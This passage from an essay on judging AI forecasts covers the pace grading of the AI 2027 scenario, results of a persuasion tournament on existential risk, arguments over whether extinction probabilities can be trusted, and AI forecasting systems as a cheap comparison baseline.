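Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario, *AI 2027*, by how fast events were moving compared with its timeline. They defined a *pace* of 100 percent as exactly on schedule and 50 percent as half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is a pace of 2/6, or 33 percent. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion.

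In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 percent, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75. The difference matters for dates. The scenario takes 33 months to get from April 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, the same story would take 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would take 44 months and end in December 2028. (In February the authors expected a somewhat later date than this arithmetic gives, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.)

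The scenario's pace can't reveal overconfidence, because it would be the same whether the authors had thought their story 5 percent or 95 percent likely. Suppose superintelligence arrives in December 2028. The pace would be 75 percent, which looks respectable. Someone who had given superintelligence a 90 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.81, and someone who had said 50 percent would get 0.25.

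Pass-or-fail grading has the opposite weakness, because it treats a claim that comes true a month late like one that never comes true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the loudest public predictions, had graded five by September 2026 and marked only one correct. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies, including a prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. Todd's judgment that company heads were only a little too fast could still be right, since a claim can miss its deadline and come true soon afterward. Five predictions, selected because they were loud, are too few to show whether his judgment or the website's grading is fairer.

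Grading one's own forecasts also leaves room for choices that affect the result:

- Averaging: taking averages by category gave Lifland and Kokotajlo a pace of 58 to 66 percent. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 and a median of 84.
- Version: METR's time horizon was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of their April 2025 model, but at only 66 percent of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. Readers in April 2025 had only the graph.
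- Starting point: they found that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start.
- Wording: they judged a passage about coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat to be right in spirit, although they doubted that many people used agents that way.

They disclosed all of this, published a spreadsheet of the quantitative predictions, and put one of the less flattering averages in the headline. But readers still have to trust that they would have made the same choices if the results had been different. An outside grader using a method fixed in April 2025 would have removed that doubt.

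### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected probabilities, which makes it a better test than records without them. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast up to 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions resolved within two years, and others ran to 2100. Participants explained their forecasts, argued with each other, and could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other people's forecasts.

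The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The AI experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter of them said 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter said 12 percent or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where they did not risk being embarrassed by the result. To support this, they cite their finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but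 not for the short run.

Participants also offered more ordinary explanations. They argued in written comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out. The format of the question may also have mattered. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this.

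By 2025, 38 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results. The first three are language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
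|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups were too pessimistic, the superforecasters more so. The results favor the experts by 2.9 to 1 if we average the ratios for the four questions, and by 65 to 1 if we multiply them. The average is safer, because multiplying assumes that the questions are independent, and all four depend on how quickly language models improved.

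Nearly all the misses described so far come from the same few years of fast progress, when test scores, time horizons, revenue and mathematical proofs all exceeded most forecasts. Someone who expected technology to move quickly would have a good record over that period without knowing much about AI.

The tournament's climate questions suggest this is a real possibility. There too, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and they were wrong. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

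Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was still no evidence that it beat assuming the trend would continue.

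### From test scores to takeover

The tournament provides little support for treating a good record on AI's abilities as a reason to trust someone's forecast of scheming or takeover. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no significant relationship between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no forecasting record could justify trusting a probability of extinction from AI. They describe three ways to persuade a skeptic that a probability is right. Two of these are to count similar past events, as car insurers do, and to calculate from a tested theory. Both methods work for asteroid impacts, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics describes the large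 ones, but neither works for extinction from AI.

The only remaining support for the forecast is the forecaster's judgment, backed by a record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings.

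Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record can conceal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. If two forecasters knew the true chance of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1 percent, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that both forecasters would have to make about a hundred million forecasts each before the better one was 95 percent likely to have the better log score, or about a trillion each for the Brier score.

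These figures are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs their small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1 percent. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, each of these rare-event questions provides 0.0025 of evidence on average, on the scale used earlier for likelihood ratios. Reaching 20 to 1 then takes 3.00/0.0025, or about 1,200 questions. That is far fewer than a hundred million, but still far more than anyone has for AI.

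The problem of rare risks matters for the dispute between 3 and 0.38 percent, but much less for near-even claims. If a forecaster says 50 percent about independent events that happen 5 percent of the time, about six questions are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of 5 percent over 50 percent. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments also loses its force near 50 percent. They think uncertain forecasters have a reason to exaggerate small risks, because the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. But moving from 45 to 55 percent lowers the penalty by 0.20 if the event happens and raises it by 0.20 if it doesn't, so forecasters have no such reason to shift their forecasts in either direction.

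The other objections apply at any probability. An estimate of a 50 percent chance of takeover has no more past cases or tested theory behind it than an estimate of 1 percent. Scheming is somewhat different because researchers can ask the same question about many models and build up a set of cases, if they agree on what counts as scheming. For forecasts of test scores and economic effects, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record is evidence of future accuracy, but they warn that forecasters often make such questions answerable by making them too narrow to matter.

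A takeover would also depend on politics and economics, where the best AI forecasters have weaker records. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The essay's technical forecasts, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and later act as agents, mostly held up, but its forecasts about politics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo points out that extending a straight line on a graph works for AI's abilities but often fails for political change.

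The numbers are still useful for finding errors in reasoning that would be hard to notice if a forecaster said only "very unlikely." Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The skeptic also gives a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the skeptic's total.

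Numerical forecasts can also be useful for an event with few close precedents. On December 15, 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had reached 45 percent by January 28, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and 70 percent by February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. The two near-even forecasts gave readers reason to prepare for both outcomes, and the rise between them showed which way the evidence was moving.

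Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is government policy. They think a state should not restrict AI development based on numbers it can't justify to the public. One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to their own claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a political principle that no forecasting record could confirm or refute.

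### AI systems as a common baseline

AI forecasting systems could cheaply supply the baseline for all these comparisons. They are usually ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7 percent in five minutes, for $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 percent.

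The best AI systems are now close to the best people on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the July 2026 scores of several systems and those of superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that on Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in spring 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026. The later gap could be due to luck, although four of the professionals did better than every individual system.

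Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts people made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. It also suspects the systems of copying prediction market prices. An older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market price they received.

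Copying market prices is a serious fault in a forecaster but not in a baseline, which should reflect what people already know. Questions about scheming and takeover seldom have a market price, though, so a good score on market questions doesn't show how well an AI system would answer them. AI systems have also been weaker on conditional forecasts, and many claims about takeover are conditional.

AI systems have underestimated AI progress as well. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Anyone who expects fast progress will look skilled compared with such a baseline while progress is fast. A tester should therefore use the recent trend as a second baseline and give credit only to forecasters who beat both.

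Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows what a shared baseline could look like. It presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons. The forecasts were made on different dates, so later ones may reflect more news.

To test near-even claims about AI, a tester could put each question to several forecasting systems on the day the forecaster answers it. At $8 a forecast, a hundred questions would cost $800 per system. If a system's forecast is 20 percent and the forecaster's is 50, the result will favor the forecaster by 2.5 to 1 if the event happens and the system by 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. Agreement among the systems should count for little, since many are built on the same few language models. The tester also has to save the answers that day, because a model released later may have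 the outcome in its training data.
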